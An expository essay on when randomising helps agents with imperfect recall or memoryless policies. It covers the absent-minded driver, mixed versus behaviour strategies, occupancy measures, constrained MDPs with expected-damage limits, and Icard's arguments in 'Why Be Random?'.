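Without a seed, the agent goes Left with probability $p$ on Monday and, independently, $q$ on Tuesday. It wins with probability $pq$ if the opponent guesses Right and $(1-p)(1-q)$ if the opponent guesses Left. It can guarantee only the smaller of the two. Their product is

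$$pq(1-p)(1-q) = p(1-p) \times q(1-q) \le \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{16},$$

since $x(1-x)$ is never more than 1/4. If both numbers were above 1/4, their product would be above 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4. Tossing a fair coin each morning achieves exactly that. The agent loses half of its guarantee because its two choices match only half the time.

This doesn't contradict Isbell's result, which takes everyone else's behaviour as fixed. If the agent knew that the opponent would guess Left, it could go Right on both days and win for certain without randomising. The agent needs the coin because the opponent may work out its strategy and choose the best reply.

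Fox and colleagues describe a game of the same form, in which Bob submits a move in advance, forgets it, and has to confirm it on the day or forfeit. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty kick, adapted from a game by Wichardt. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, and can score only if the two choices match.

A general strategy randomises both at the start and along the way. An agent that can use one gets the better result in each example, 4/3 on the highway and 1/2 against the guesser. It cannot get more than 4/3 on the highway because, for a single agent, a general strategy is an average of behaviour strategies and so is worth no more than the best of them.

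### Why there may be no equilibrium

Forgetting can also leave a game without a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The guessing game is an example if the agent can use only behaviour strategies and the opponent wants the agent to lose. Let $g$ be the probability that the opponent guesses Left.

If $g$ is more than 1/2, the agent should go Right on both days. But then the opponent should always guess Right, which makes $g$ zero. The same argument rules out any $g$ below 1/2. If $g$ is exactly 1/2, the agent's only best replies are to go Left on both days or Right on both days with certainty, since any other odds risk going different ways on the two days. Against either of these, the opponent would always guess that side, so no pair of strategies is stable. If the agent has to reveal its odds first, it can secure only 1/4.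 If the opponent has to reveal first, the agent can always get at least 1/2.

Fox and colleagues trace the failure to a condition in Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which a standard proof that equilibria exist relies on. A player's best replies must form a convex set, so anything between two best replies must also be a best reply. Against a fair guess, the odds $(p, q) = (1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$ are both best replies, worth 1/2, but the point halfway between them, $(1/2, 1/2)$, is worth only 1/4. For mixed strategies, halfway between "Left, Left" and "Right, Right" is the Sunday coin, which is also worth 1/2. The condition then holds, and the game has an equilibrium in which the agent uses the Sunday coin and the opponent tosses a fair coin.

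Absent-mindedness can also leave a game with no equilibrium in behaviour strategies, as another of Fox and colleagues' games shows. A penny starts heads up and Bob decides whether to turn it over. When he sees heads, he can't remember whether he has already decided, so he decides again. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) regard behaviour strategies as the more natural class under imperfect recall, so for them the missing equilibria are a substantive problem. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) prove that deciding whether a game has such an equilibrium is computationally hard, even for games between two players with opposed interests.

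### The initial draw as a variable

Game trees show what an agent knows at each decision, but not how it randomises. Fox and colleagues use influence diagrams to show how it randomises. An influence diagram is a graph with a node for each chance event, decision and payoff. An arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides. The two-day game has no arrow from Monday's decision to Tuesday's, because on Tuesday the agent does not know what it decided on Monday.

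Both games about Bob lack that arrow, so its absence does not separate forgetfulness from absent-mindedness. Fox and colleagues therefore add a node for each decision rule (the odds with which the agent decides) and draw an arrow from it to every decision it governs. Each of these arrows stands for one independent draw. The forgetful agent has two rules with one arrow each, so it can choose different odds for Monday and Tuesday. The driver has one rule with two arrows, so he draws twice from the same odds.

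A mixed strategy requires another node, whose value is the pure policy that the agent draws at the start. Arrows lead from this node to all the agent's decisions, which involve no further chance. In the driver's diagram, the node's value is either "exit" or "continue", and it applies at both junctions. For a general strategy, the node's value is a set of odds instead of a pure policy, and the agent uses those odds to draw an action at each decision.

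According to Fox and colleagues, this extra node changes the game's specification. The forgetful agent's decision on Tuesday still has no arrow from Monday, but it now has one from the seed, which also influenced Monday's action.

The diagrams also help to identify games that still have an equilibrium in behaviour strategies when an agent forgets. In the guessing game, the best odds for Monday depend on the odds for Tuesday, and vice versa. If no agent's own decision rules depend on each other in this circular way, and no agent is absent-minded, the game always has such an equilibrium. Fox and colleagues call this condition sufficient recall. It is weaker than perfect recall, and a computer can check it quickly.

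### Is randomness memory in disguise?

Tewolde and colleagues exclude mixed strategies from both of their papers. They explain in 2026 that such strategies "imply a form of memory mechanism", which defeats the purpose of studying agents that forget. Some of these agents forget by design, as in their example of a medical system that looks for blood donors and has to delete what it learns about unsuitable candidates.

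They are right about its effect in the two-day game, because the seed reveals Monday's action with certainty for the Sunday coin and with 90% confidence for the two bent coins.

However, a pure policy allows the same inference. An agent that remembers deciding to go Left on both days knows on Tuesday that it went Left on Monday. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to the papers that discussed the driver, Piccione and Rubinstein point out that someone who cannot memorise a detailed report may still remember the conclusion about what to do later. A person who tosses a coin on Sunday and resolves to go Left needs to remember only the resolution, as she would if she had made it without a coin, so the seed adds no burden for her. But a computer program whose instructions are fixed before it runs must store the result of any draw it makes while running, and a pure policy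 needs no such storage. The objection to mixed strategies is therefore strong for an agent that must keep nothing from one decision to the next except its instructions, but weak for one that can remember a plan.

The driver cannot use a seed to work out where he is, because it is the same at both junctions. He needs something that can differ between them. In a comment on the blog post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2010), a reader proposes that he use a coin. At each junction he continues if it shows heads or exits if it shows tails, turning it over before he drives on. If the coin shows heads at the first junction, he exits at the second; otherwise he exits at the first. He gets home half the time, twice as often as with a fair toss at each junction. The reader calls this "probabilistic memory".

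The coin serves as the driver's memory, and only its starting side is random. If he places it heads up before leaving the bar, he gets home every time. In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein don't allow the driver to use anything external to keep track of what he would otherwise forget.

| What the driver has | Disaster | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw in the bar, at its best | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
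| A fresh draw at each junction, exiting with probability 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| A coin that he turns over, with a random side up at first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| A coin that he turns over, with heads up at first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A model by Gilboa, which Piccione and Rubinstein discuss in their reply, replaces the driver with two agents, each equally likely to face the first junction. If one always exits and the other always continues, the expected payoff is also 2. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the original driver can't achieve this. Knowing which of the two agents he is would give him the same kind of information as the coin.

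Pseudo-random number generators are a harder case, and commenters on an online forum have disagreed about them. Each generator calculates a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value. One commenter argued that it must keep track of its place in the sequence, or it would return the same number every time, so an agent using one has a limited kind of memory. The example was an agent with amnesia that paints marbles one after another and needs about two-thirds of its numbers to fall below 2/3. A supply of poker chips would serve the same purpose without appearing random.

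This is true of the machine, but whether the driver can use that memory depends on what he knows. If he knows that the first two numbers will be 0.2 and 0.9, he can adopt the rule "exit if the number is above 0.5" and get home every time. If he knows nothing about the starting value, and the numbers look to him like independent draws, he cannot tell from them how often he has used the generator, and the best he can do is the usual 4/3.

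Another commenter suggested a physical source such as radioactive decay, which doesn't need to store anything. Someone else replied that producing different outputs on different occasions already gives an agent part of what memory would give it. That stretches the word "memory" too far. A fresh draw has the same odds at both junctions, so the driver can't learn from the result which one he has reached. The draw only lets him act differently at two places he can't tell apart.

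### Does the plan still look best at the junction?

The driver example is best known for a second puzzle. Suppose he can't randomise and has decided in the bar to continue, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches a junction, he considers it equally likely to be the first or the second, because his plan takes him through both. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to change his plan. Yet he always knew that he would reach a junction, and his preferences have not changed.

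Randomising doesn't remove the puzzle. If the plan is to continue with probability 2/3, he reaches the first junction every time and the second two-thirds of the time, so on reaching a junction he believes that it is the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he now chooses a new probability $p$, for this junction and for any later one, he expects

$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p).$$

The original $p = 2/3$ is worth 1.6 by this measure, but $p = 1/3$ is worth 1.8. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that exiting with probability 5/9 is the only policy he would not want to revise in this way. That policy is worth just 32/27, or about 1.19, when judged from the bar.

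The calculation assumes that the driver at the junction sets the odds for every remaining draw. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. As Piccione and Rubinstein report their argument, the driver can determine his action only at the junction where he is, so he must take his behaviour at the other one as given. Exiting is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing from the first junction is worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2, because he will exit at the second with probability 1/3. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 overall. Since the two actions are worth the same, he has no reason to abandon the plan.

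Everyone in this dispute can agree that exiting with probability 1/3 is the best plan to make in the bar. They disagree about whether the driver at a junction chooses the odds for all his remaining draws or the result of a single draw. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein describe a case of the first kind, in which a program makes the draw at each junction. The driver can replace it with another program that will also run at any later junction, so he controls more than his current action. They consider both assumptions reasonable but neither correct in all cases. That seems right, since the example doesn't specify what the driver can change on the road.

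### Updateless agents with and without a coin

An agent that never reconsiders its plan avoids the second puzzle. Under updateless decision theory, which researchers on artificial agents have developed largely in online discussion, an agent chooses a whole policy in advance and carries it out whatever it later learns about its situation. Single-player games with imperfect recall are a natural model for this, but the modeller has to specify whether a policy may include new random draws during play.

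A participant in one such discussion objected that behaviour strategies were an unstated assumption of the model. If a strategy is a distribution over functions from information sets to actions, a single player never gains from randomising, and the driver cannot do better than 1. The objector illustrated the difference with two identical copies of an agent in identical situations, who must each choose A or B and win only if they choose differently. If the agent's choice is a function of its situation, the copies always choose the same option and lose, but if each copy can randomise independently, they win half the time. The objector considered it an empirical question which of these describes a real agent.

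The modeller replied that the driver could surely toss a coin at each junction. The objector partly agreed, because the two junctions are indistinguishable to the driver but physically different, so the coin could land differently at each even in a deterministic world. The discussion ended with two kinds of updateless agent, a deterministic one and a randomising one, which is the same agent with a fair coin it can toss as often as it likes without penalty.

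In the driver's case, "toss" becomes a third option alongside "exit" and "continue", and always choosing it is a pure policy. He can get the odds he wants by tossing a fair coin twice, exiting on two heads, continuing if the results differ, and repeating both tosses on two tails. He then exits with probability 1/3, and his pure policy has an expected payoff of 4/3.

So the modeller can place the randomness in the agent or in its surroundings, but this doesn't settle whether the agent has a random device. Piccione and Rubinstein say in their reply that the availability of such devices is "not at all obvious", and copied software shows why. If two copies of a program use the same pseudo-random generator with the same starting value, they will get the same numbers, make the same choice and lose the matching game every time.

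### Agents with no memory at all

The driver's problem is common in reinforcement learning, where researchers often restrict an agent to policies that depend only on its current observation. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) describe this restriction as an extreme form of imperfect recall. Fox and colleagues classify such an agent as absent-minded because it uses one decision rule for all its decisions.

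The forum post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* gives an example with two states, 1a and 1b, that look the same to the agent. In 1a, action A gives a reward of $-R$ and leaves the agent in 1a, while action B gives $R$ and moves it to 1b. In 1b the actions are reversed, so B gives $-R$ and leaves the agent in 1b, while A gives $R$ and moves it back to 1a. The agent does not see its rewards as it goes, because it could use them to work out which state it was in.

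An agent that always takes the same action loses $R$ on every turn, except possibly the first. Drawing one of these two policies at the start changes nothing, because both end in the same trap. Now suppose that the agent makes a fresh draw on every turn and takes A with probability $p$. In the long run it spends a fraction $p$ of its time in 1a and $1-p$ in 1b. Its average reward per turn is

$$p(1-2p)R + (1-p)(2p-1)R = -(1-2p)^2R.$$

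This is negative for every $p$ except 1/2, where it is zero. A fair toss on every turn is therefore the best memoryless policy.

An agent that can remember its last action does far better by alternating between A and B. If it starts with the wrong action, it loses $R$ once, then earns $R$ on every later turn. The alternating policy is deterministic, but it needs one bit of memory. The agent could store that bit in a coin that it turns over after each action.

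When several agents share an environment with no final turn, restricting them to memoryless policies can also leave them without an equilibrium. Fox and colleagues attribute this to absent-mindedness, because an equilibrium in behaviour strategies always exists if the agents can use a different decision rule at each time step.

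## Do two policies with the same averages behave alike?

If an agent always sees the full state of its environment, a policy that depends only on the current state can match the averages of any other policy. Memory therefore cannot raise the agent's average reward, though it can help a great deal when the agent sees only part of the state. Two policies with the same averages can still produce very different individual runs.

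### Counting visits to each state

In a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. The process also has a probability of starting in each state and a reward for each action in each state. Many models add a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one. Researchers call one run through the process a trial.

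The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the expected number of times that it takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, with later visits discounted:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\Big].$$

The bold 1 equals 1 if the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. Expected total reward depends on the policy only through these numbers:

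$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected total reward, whatever the rewards are.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that every policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, which looks only at the current state. The stationary policy takes each action in proportion to how often the original takes it in that state:

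$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_\pi(s)},$$

where $\mu_\pi(s)$ is the total for state $s$ over all actions. To see why this works, note that every visit to a state is either the start of a run or an arrival from an earlier state. Under any policy,

$$\mu_\pi(s) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, \mu_\pi(s',a'),$$

where $p_0$ gives the odds for the first state and $P$ the odds for the next one. By the definition of $\tilde\pi$, we can replace $\mu_\pi(s',a')$ with $\mu_\pi(s')\,\tilde\pi(a' \mid s')$. This gives the equation that determines how often $\tilde\pi$ itself visits each state. With finitely many states and a discount factor below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure.

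Laroche and colleagues knew of this discounted, finite case only from unpublished lecture notes, but Feinberg and Piunovskiy had already cited several earlier proofs in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018).

The theorem also covers a mixture, where the agent draws a policy at the start of each run and follows it to the end. The mixture's occupancy measure is the weighted average of its component policies' occupancy measures, and the same division gives the matching stationary policy. In each state, this policy weights the components' action probabilities by how often each component visits the state, as well as by its chance of being drawn. Suppose a mixture draws one of two policies with equal probability. The first visits a state nine times per run and always goes Left there, while the second visits it once and goes Right. Ignoring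 discounting, the matching policy goes Left in that state with probability 9/10 rather than 1/2, because nine-tenths of the mixture's visits to the state come from the first policy.

The division resembles the one in Kuhn's theorem, except that Kuhn's formula conditions on everything the agent has observed and done, and this one conditions only on the current state. If the state included the whole history, the two formulas would coincide and the policies would be outcome-equivalent, but with a less detailed state only the averages match.

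Laroche and colleagues illustrate the difference with a process that has one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". A policy that continues nine times and then stops always makes ten decisions. Without discounting, the matching stationary policy stops with probability 1/10 at every step. It also makes ten decisions on average, but one run in ten ends at the first decision, and about 12% of runs last more than twenty. The matching policy depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it stops with probability of about 0.06 at every step, because later steps count for less.

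### One unit of damage on average

In the two-day example, suppose going Left causes one unit of damage and the agent must keep its expected total damage to at most one unit. A problem with this kind of limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. The agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping the expected totals of other quantities within bounds.

An agent that tosses one coin for both days causes two units of damage or none, with equal probability. An agent that tosses a coin each day causes two units with probability 1/4, one unit with probability 1/2 and none with probability 1/4. An agent that goes Left on Monday and Right on Tuesday always causes exactly one unit. All three average one unit and meet the limit, but the first exceeds one unit in half of its runs, the second in a quarter and the third in none.

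If both days count as the same state, all three policies have the same occupancy measure, with one expected Left and one expected Right. If the day is part of the state, the single toss and the daily toss still have the same measure, but "Left, then Right" has a different one because it always goes Left on Monday.

Policies that exceed the limit about equally often can still differ in how far they exceed it. Over 100 days with a limit of 50 units in expectation, a single toss exceeds 50 units half the time, and a daily toss does so 46% of the time. But whenever the single toss exceeds the limit, it causes 100 units of damage, while the daily toss causes more than 60 units in fewer than 2% of runs. Going Left on alternate days always causes exactly 50 units.

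An occupancy measure can capture these differences if the state includes the damage so far. In the two-day case, this splits Tuesday into "Tuesday with one unit already" and "Tuesday with none". The expected number of Lefts in the first state equals the probability of exceeding one unit, which is 1/2 for the single toss, 1/4 for the daily toss and 0 for "Left, then Right".

### Variety within a run and across runs

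Some goals are not sums of rewards. Suppose the agent wants variety in its actions. A common measure of variety is entropy, which for two actions with frequencies $x$ and $1-x$ is

$$H = -x \log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x).$$

Entropy is 1 bit when the agent takes both actions equally often and 0 when it takes only one. We can average the behaviour over many runs and then compute the entropy, or compute the entropy of each run and then average the results.

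| Policy | Average damage | Runs with more than one unit | Entropy of the averaged behaviour | Average entropy within a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One toss for both days | 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A toss each day | 1 | 1/4 | 1 bit | 1/2 bit |
| Left, then Right | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The single toss has no variety within a run, because each run is LL or RR. Under the daily toss, half the runs contain both actions. Over many runs, all three policies go Left half the time on average, so the first calculation gives 1 bit for each. The first calculation can never give less than the second, because entropy is concave, so the average of the entropies is at most the entropy of the average (Jensen's inequality).

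*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) studies the same contrast for agents exploring an environment, using the variety of states instead of actions. In one example, the agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to visit every state. Among policies that depend only on the current state, the one with the highest entropy of average state visits chooses a room at random each time the agent is in the middle. In some runs, the agent then explores one room twice and never enters the other. An agent that remembers where it has been can visit both rooms in every run without randomising.

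A deterministic policy that can use the whole history is always enough to maximise the average entropy within a run. Policies that see only the current state and the time fall short of that maximum whenever the best of them has to randomise. However, finding the best history-dependent policy is computationally hard.

### Many trials or one

Entropy is one case of a wider class of goals in convex reinforcement learning, where the objective is a convex or concave function of how often the agent visits each state. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two objectives. If $d$ is the record of visits in one run and $F$ is the function that scores it, these are

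$$F(\mathbb{E}[d]) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[F(d)].$$

One objective applies a scoring function $F$ to the average over infinitely many trials, and the other applies $F$ to each trial and averages the scores. The two objectives agree if $F$ is a sum of rewards, but they can disagree if the agent has to imitate an expert, avoid risk or explore.

Mutti and colleagues argue that most research optimises the many-trial objective even when the agent will have only a few trials, or just one. For example, an investor deploys a trading strategy once, and a good average over many hypothetical repetitions doesn't help if that one attempt fails. They prove an upper bound on the loss from optimising the wrong objective. The bound is proportional to one over the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials.

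They also compare the best policy for each objective in three small simulated processes. In an exploration task with six steps, the best single-trial policy visits the states equally often in every run. The best many-trial policy randomises in all three states and sometimes visits them unevenly. In an imitation task, where the expert spends a third of its time in one state and two-thirds in the other, the single-trial policy reproduces those proportions exactly in every run, while the many-trial policy does so only on average. The researchers chose these toy problems for their simplicity, so the results show that the gap exists but not how large it is in practice.

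They count reinforcement learning with linear constraints among the objectives for which one trial and many trials are equivalent. This is true if the constraint limits the expected total, but the damage example is a counterexample if the limit has to hold in each run.

The gap can remain even when runs go on for ever, as Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) show in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*. Mutti and colleagues had suggested that it fades. In Santos, Sardinha and Melo's example, the agent's first action takes it to one of two states, where it stays for ever. The agent wants to minimise the sum of the squared discounted shares of time it spends in each state, which favours an even spread. If it chooses with a fair coin and the discount factor is 0.9, the averaged behaviour scores 0.415, but every single run scores 0.82. Pooling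 the visits from ten independent runs would reduce the gap to a tenth.

As with the Sunday coin, one draw decides everything that follows, so the entropy within a run is zero whatever its length. With a fresh toss each day, the average entropy within a run rises from 0.5 bits over two days to about 0.92 over ten and 0.99 over a hundred.

*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) proves that, in discounted processes that never end, the best stationary policy can be worse than the best policy that also depends on the time, which can itself be worse than the best policy that uses the whole history. The paper's method adds to the state a running record of visits and, before each action, simulates possible continuations to find the most promising. In the paper's experiments, it outperforms the methods it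 is compared with. The many-trial objective remains in use, for instance in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (2026), which defines its loss on the distribution of states and actions that a policy induces.

### How many pure policies does a mixture need?

With finitely many states and actions, an agent that cares only about its expected total reward and expected total damage never needs to mix more than three deterministic policies. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with expected reward on one axis and expected damage on the other. A mixture of two policies lies on the line between their points. Feinberg and Piunovskiy report that the achievable points are exactly those that mixtures of deterministic stationary policies can reach. These points form a polygon with deterministic policies at its corners. Any point in a polygon lies in a triangle formed by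 three of its corners, so three policies are enough. With $d$ criteria, the same argument gives $d+1$.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, extend this result to a large class of processes with infinitely many states. The process must eventually enter a set of states where it stays for good and earns nothing. The expected time it spends outside that set after step $n$ must also shrink to zero as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for all policies. For any policy in such a process, some mixture of at most $d+1$ deterministic stationary policies has the same $d$ expected totals. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau point out that such a mixture is easy to run because it needs only one random draw, at the start.

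They also give a formula for the smallest number of policies needed, but it can overestimate. Suppose the two criteria are the expected number of Lefts on Monday and on Tuesday, and the target is 1/2 for each. The four pure policies LL, LR, RL and RR are the corners of a square, with the target at its centre. The formula uses the dimension of the smallest face (corner, edge or whole square) that contains the target. Here that face is the whole square, so the formula gives three. But the centre is halfway between LL and RR, so the Sunday coin reaches it with two. This doesn't affect the result that $d+1$ policies are enough.

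Sometimes the agent doesn't need to randomise. Feinberg and Piunovskiy prove that for any policy, some deterministic policy has the same expected totals if the process is "atomless", which means that no individual state ever has positive probability. For example, instead of flipping a coin, an agent that sees the exact temperature each morning could go Left whenever it is below the median.

### Learning programs that return a mixture

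Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, describe how mixtures arise when a program learns a constrained task by trial and error. In a common method, the program learns the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty for each unit of damage. It then raises the penalty if damage exceeded the limit and lowers it if damage was below the limit. For any fixed penalty, some deterministic policy is optimal, so the program keeps switching between deterministic policies.

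Suppose that going Left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage. If the penalty per unit of damage is below 1, the best policy is always to go Left, which breaks the limit of one expected unit of damage over the two days. If the penalty is above 1, the best policy is always to go Right, which earns nothing. At a penalty of exactly 1 the policies tie, so the program cannot choose between them from the penalty alone. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two agents in which one solution at the critical penalty stays within the limit and another breaks it.

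According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier programs of this type that learn without a model of the environment do not settle on one good policy. The programs' guarantees apply to an agent that stores every policy used in training and draws one at random for each new run. If half the stored policies always go Left and half always go Right, this draw is the Sunday coin. Zhou and colleagues warn that such a mixture may be far from optimal in any single run.

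Their own program returns a single policy that randomises as it acts. It relies on an older result that, with $N$ constraints, some optimal policy makes at most $N$ random decisions, provided the policy can depend on the time step. The two-day example has one constraint. With a limit of one expected unit, "Left, then Right" is optimal and makes no random decisions. With a limit of 1.5, the agent can go Left on Monday and toss a fair coin on Tuesday, which is one random decision.

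The program first works out where random decisions are necessary and which actions they involve. This leaves a limited set of deterministic policies, and the program learns how much weight to give each. It then follows the resulting mixture, estimates how often the mixture takes each action in each state at each step, and divides as in the formula above to obtain one policy. If the problem meets a technical separation condition, the learning succeeds with high probability, meaning that this policy is close to optimal and satisfies the constraints. The constraints apply to expected totals, so even a policy that satisfies them can exceed the limit in a particular run.

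Converting a mixture into a step-by-step policy can raise or lower how often damage exceeds one unit. Converting the Sunday coin into the matching daily toss lowers it from half of runs to a quarter. A mixture that picks "Left, then Right" or "Right, then Left" with equal probability causes exactly one unit of damage in every run. It goes Left half the time on each day, so converting it also gives the daily toss, which raises the share of runs exceeding one unit from zero to a quarter.

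### What "in expectation" promises for one run

If damage is never negative, a limit on expected damage also limits the probability of large damage in a single run. By Markov's inequality, if the expected damage is at most one unit, the probability of $k$ units or more is at most $1/k$, so two or more units happen at most half the time, and ten or more at most a tenth of the time. The bound cannot be improved without further information, because the Sunday coin causes two units exactly half the time.

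Someone who sees only one run also cannot tell whether the agent met the limit. The single toss and the daily toss both meet it, but either can cause two units of damage in a run. A policy that goes Left on both days 90% of the time and Right on both days otherwise far exceeds the limit, but it causes no damage in 10% of runs.

Over many runs, average damage settles near its expected value if the agent makes a new, independent draw for each run. If the agent draws a policy from the mixture once and keeps it, the average need not settle there. For example, if an agent tosses the Sunday coin once and repeats the result every week, its expected damage is still one unit a week, but it will actually cause either two units every week or none.

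A person who needs every run to stay within the limit has to require that directly, for example by including the damage so far in the state and ruling out any action that would exceed the limit. The agent can still randomise. It can toss a coin to choose Monday's action and take the other action on Tuesday, so that neither day's action is predictable before the toss but every run causes exactly one unit of damage.

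## When can randomising beat a fixed choice?

An agent that maximises expected utility, and has a definite probability for everything it is unsure about, never gains by drawing its policy at random. Suppose a mixed strategy selects the pure policies $f_1, \dots, f_n$ with probabilities $m_1, \dots, m_n$. The probability of any course of events is then the average of its probabilities under the separate policies, weighted by the $m_i$. Expected utility is the same weighted average:

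$$EU(m) = \sum_i m_i\, EU(f_i) \le \max_i EU(f_i).$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one pure policy in the draw does at least as well as the draw itself. The draw matches the best pure policy only if every policy with a positive probability is among the best. An agent may therefore randomise between tied options but never needs to.

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, asks whether a driver at an empty junction should ever toss a coin to decide whether to stop at the stop sign. Suppose stopping costs her 1.1 in time and brake wear, a fine costs 20, and a patrol officer is watching with probability 0.1. Driving through costs 2 on average and tossing a fair coin costs 1.55, so she should stop. The same reasoning applies against an opponent. A rock-paper-scissors player who thinks her opponent is even slightly more likely to play rock than paper or scissors should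 play paper rather than randomise.

### What the argument assumes

The proof requires the agent to have a single probability distribution and to value a policy by its average result. It does not cover an agent that judges policies by their worst case.

The state of the world must also not depend on whether the agent randomises. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors learns the player's probabilities before choosing, a player who makes any fixed choice is certain to lose, while one who plays each move with equal probability breaks even on average. Icard excludes such cases because randomising is trivially useful in them. For a similar reason, the draw must have no benefit or drawback of its own. It would have a benefit, for example, for someone who thinks a lottery is fairer than a decision.

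Finally, the agent must be able to follow each pure policy, and its random behaviour must be a mixture of those policies. The absent-minded driver gains from a fresh draw at each junction because no mixture of "exit" and "continue" produces the same behaviour. A limit on expected damage can also break this condition, since a mixture may meet the limit even if one of its policies does not.

If there are infinitely many policies, there may be no best one, but a random choice among them is still worth no more than at least one of the policies it could select.

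### Randomised rules in statistics

In statistics, a decision rule turns data into a decision, and its risk is its expected loss in a given state of the world. A Bayes rule minimises the average risk under a prior, which is a probability distribution over the states before the data come in. A minimax rule minimises the largest risk across the states. The averaging argument applies to Bayes rules, so a statistician who uses one never needs to randomise, but a minimax rule sometimes requires a random draw.

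Suppose a statistician sees one toss of a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and has to say which it is. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the probability of error.

| Rule | Error if fair | Error if two-headed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "fair" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always say "two-headed" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go by the toss: "two-headed" after heads, "fair" after tails | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
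| Draw: "always fair" with probability 1/3, "go by the toss" with probability 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The only other pure rule, which answers "fair" after heads and "two-headed" after tails, has a worst-case error rate of 1. So no pure rule guarantees an error rate below 1/2, while the random draw guarantees 1/3.

No rule can guarantee an error probability below 1/3. Suppose the prior probability of a two-headed coin is 1/3. "Always fair" and "go by the toss" then both have an average error of 1/3, and the other two pure rules have 2/3, so no mixture of the four can average less than 1/3. A rule's worst case is never lower than its average. With this prior, the minimax rule is also a Bayes rule, but so are the two pure rules it draws between, so randomising helps only someone who wants the worst-case guarantee.

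Statisticians have a similar disagreement about experiments. Icard describes a trial with four participants, two of whom have an attribute that might affect the outcome. A researcher who is certain that nothing else matters should put one of these two in each group. If she picks two people for treatment completely at random, two of the six possible choices put both people with the attribute in the same group. Defenders of randomised trials reply that nobody can list everything that might matter. The case for randomising is also stronger when the aim is to convince someone else. A sceptical regulator may look for a flaw in any fixed assignment, so the regulator's response depends on whether the researcher randomised, and the averaging argument no longer applies.

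### Agents short of time or memory

Icard argues that there are essentially two good reasons to randomise. One is that an agent may have to act before it has worked out what to do. If the best option it has found by then involves a random draw, it should take that option. For example, a penalty kicker with no time to study the goalkeeper can toss a coin to choose a side, which gives him an even chance of shooting to the opposite side from the goalkeeper.

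This reason avoids the Bayesian objection without refuting it, because the proof applies to agents with probabilities and the kicker has not yet formed any. But going left takes no more thought than tossing a coin, so lack of time doesn't explain why the toss is better. It must be better because it guarantees an even chance against any goalkeeper, including one who has guessed the kicker's habits. That is worst-case reasoning, whereas a Bayesian would tell the kicker to follow whatever hunch he has. Icard quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that every randomised method has a better non-randomised alternative that "requires more thinking". Icard replies that an agent sometimes has to act without that extra thinking.

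According to Icard, most complexity theorists now doubt that randomness makes hard yes-or-no problems faster to solve. They expect that if a randomised program can reliably solve such a problem in a feasible time, a deterministic program can too.

Icard's other reason is limited memory, which can justify randomising even for an agent that can work out the best plan without effort. Suppose the driver will meet 35 stop signs, with the same fine and the same chance of a patrol at each. Wear on the car builds up, so stopping $K$ times costs $1.1^K$ in total. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through 3, which costs about 27.1, but she has to keep count to follow it. If she remembers nothing about earlier signs, her only pure policies are to stop every time, which costs 28.1, and never to stop, which costs 70 in expected fines alone. Picking one of these two policies at random at the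 start costs at least 28.1 on average. If she instead randomises independently at each sign, driving through with probability 0.1, her expected cost is about 27.4.

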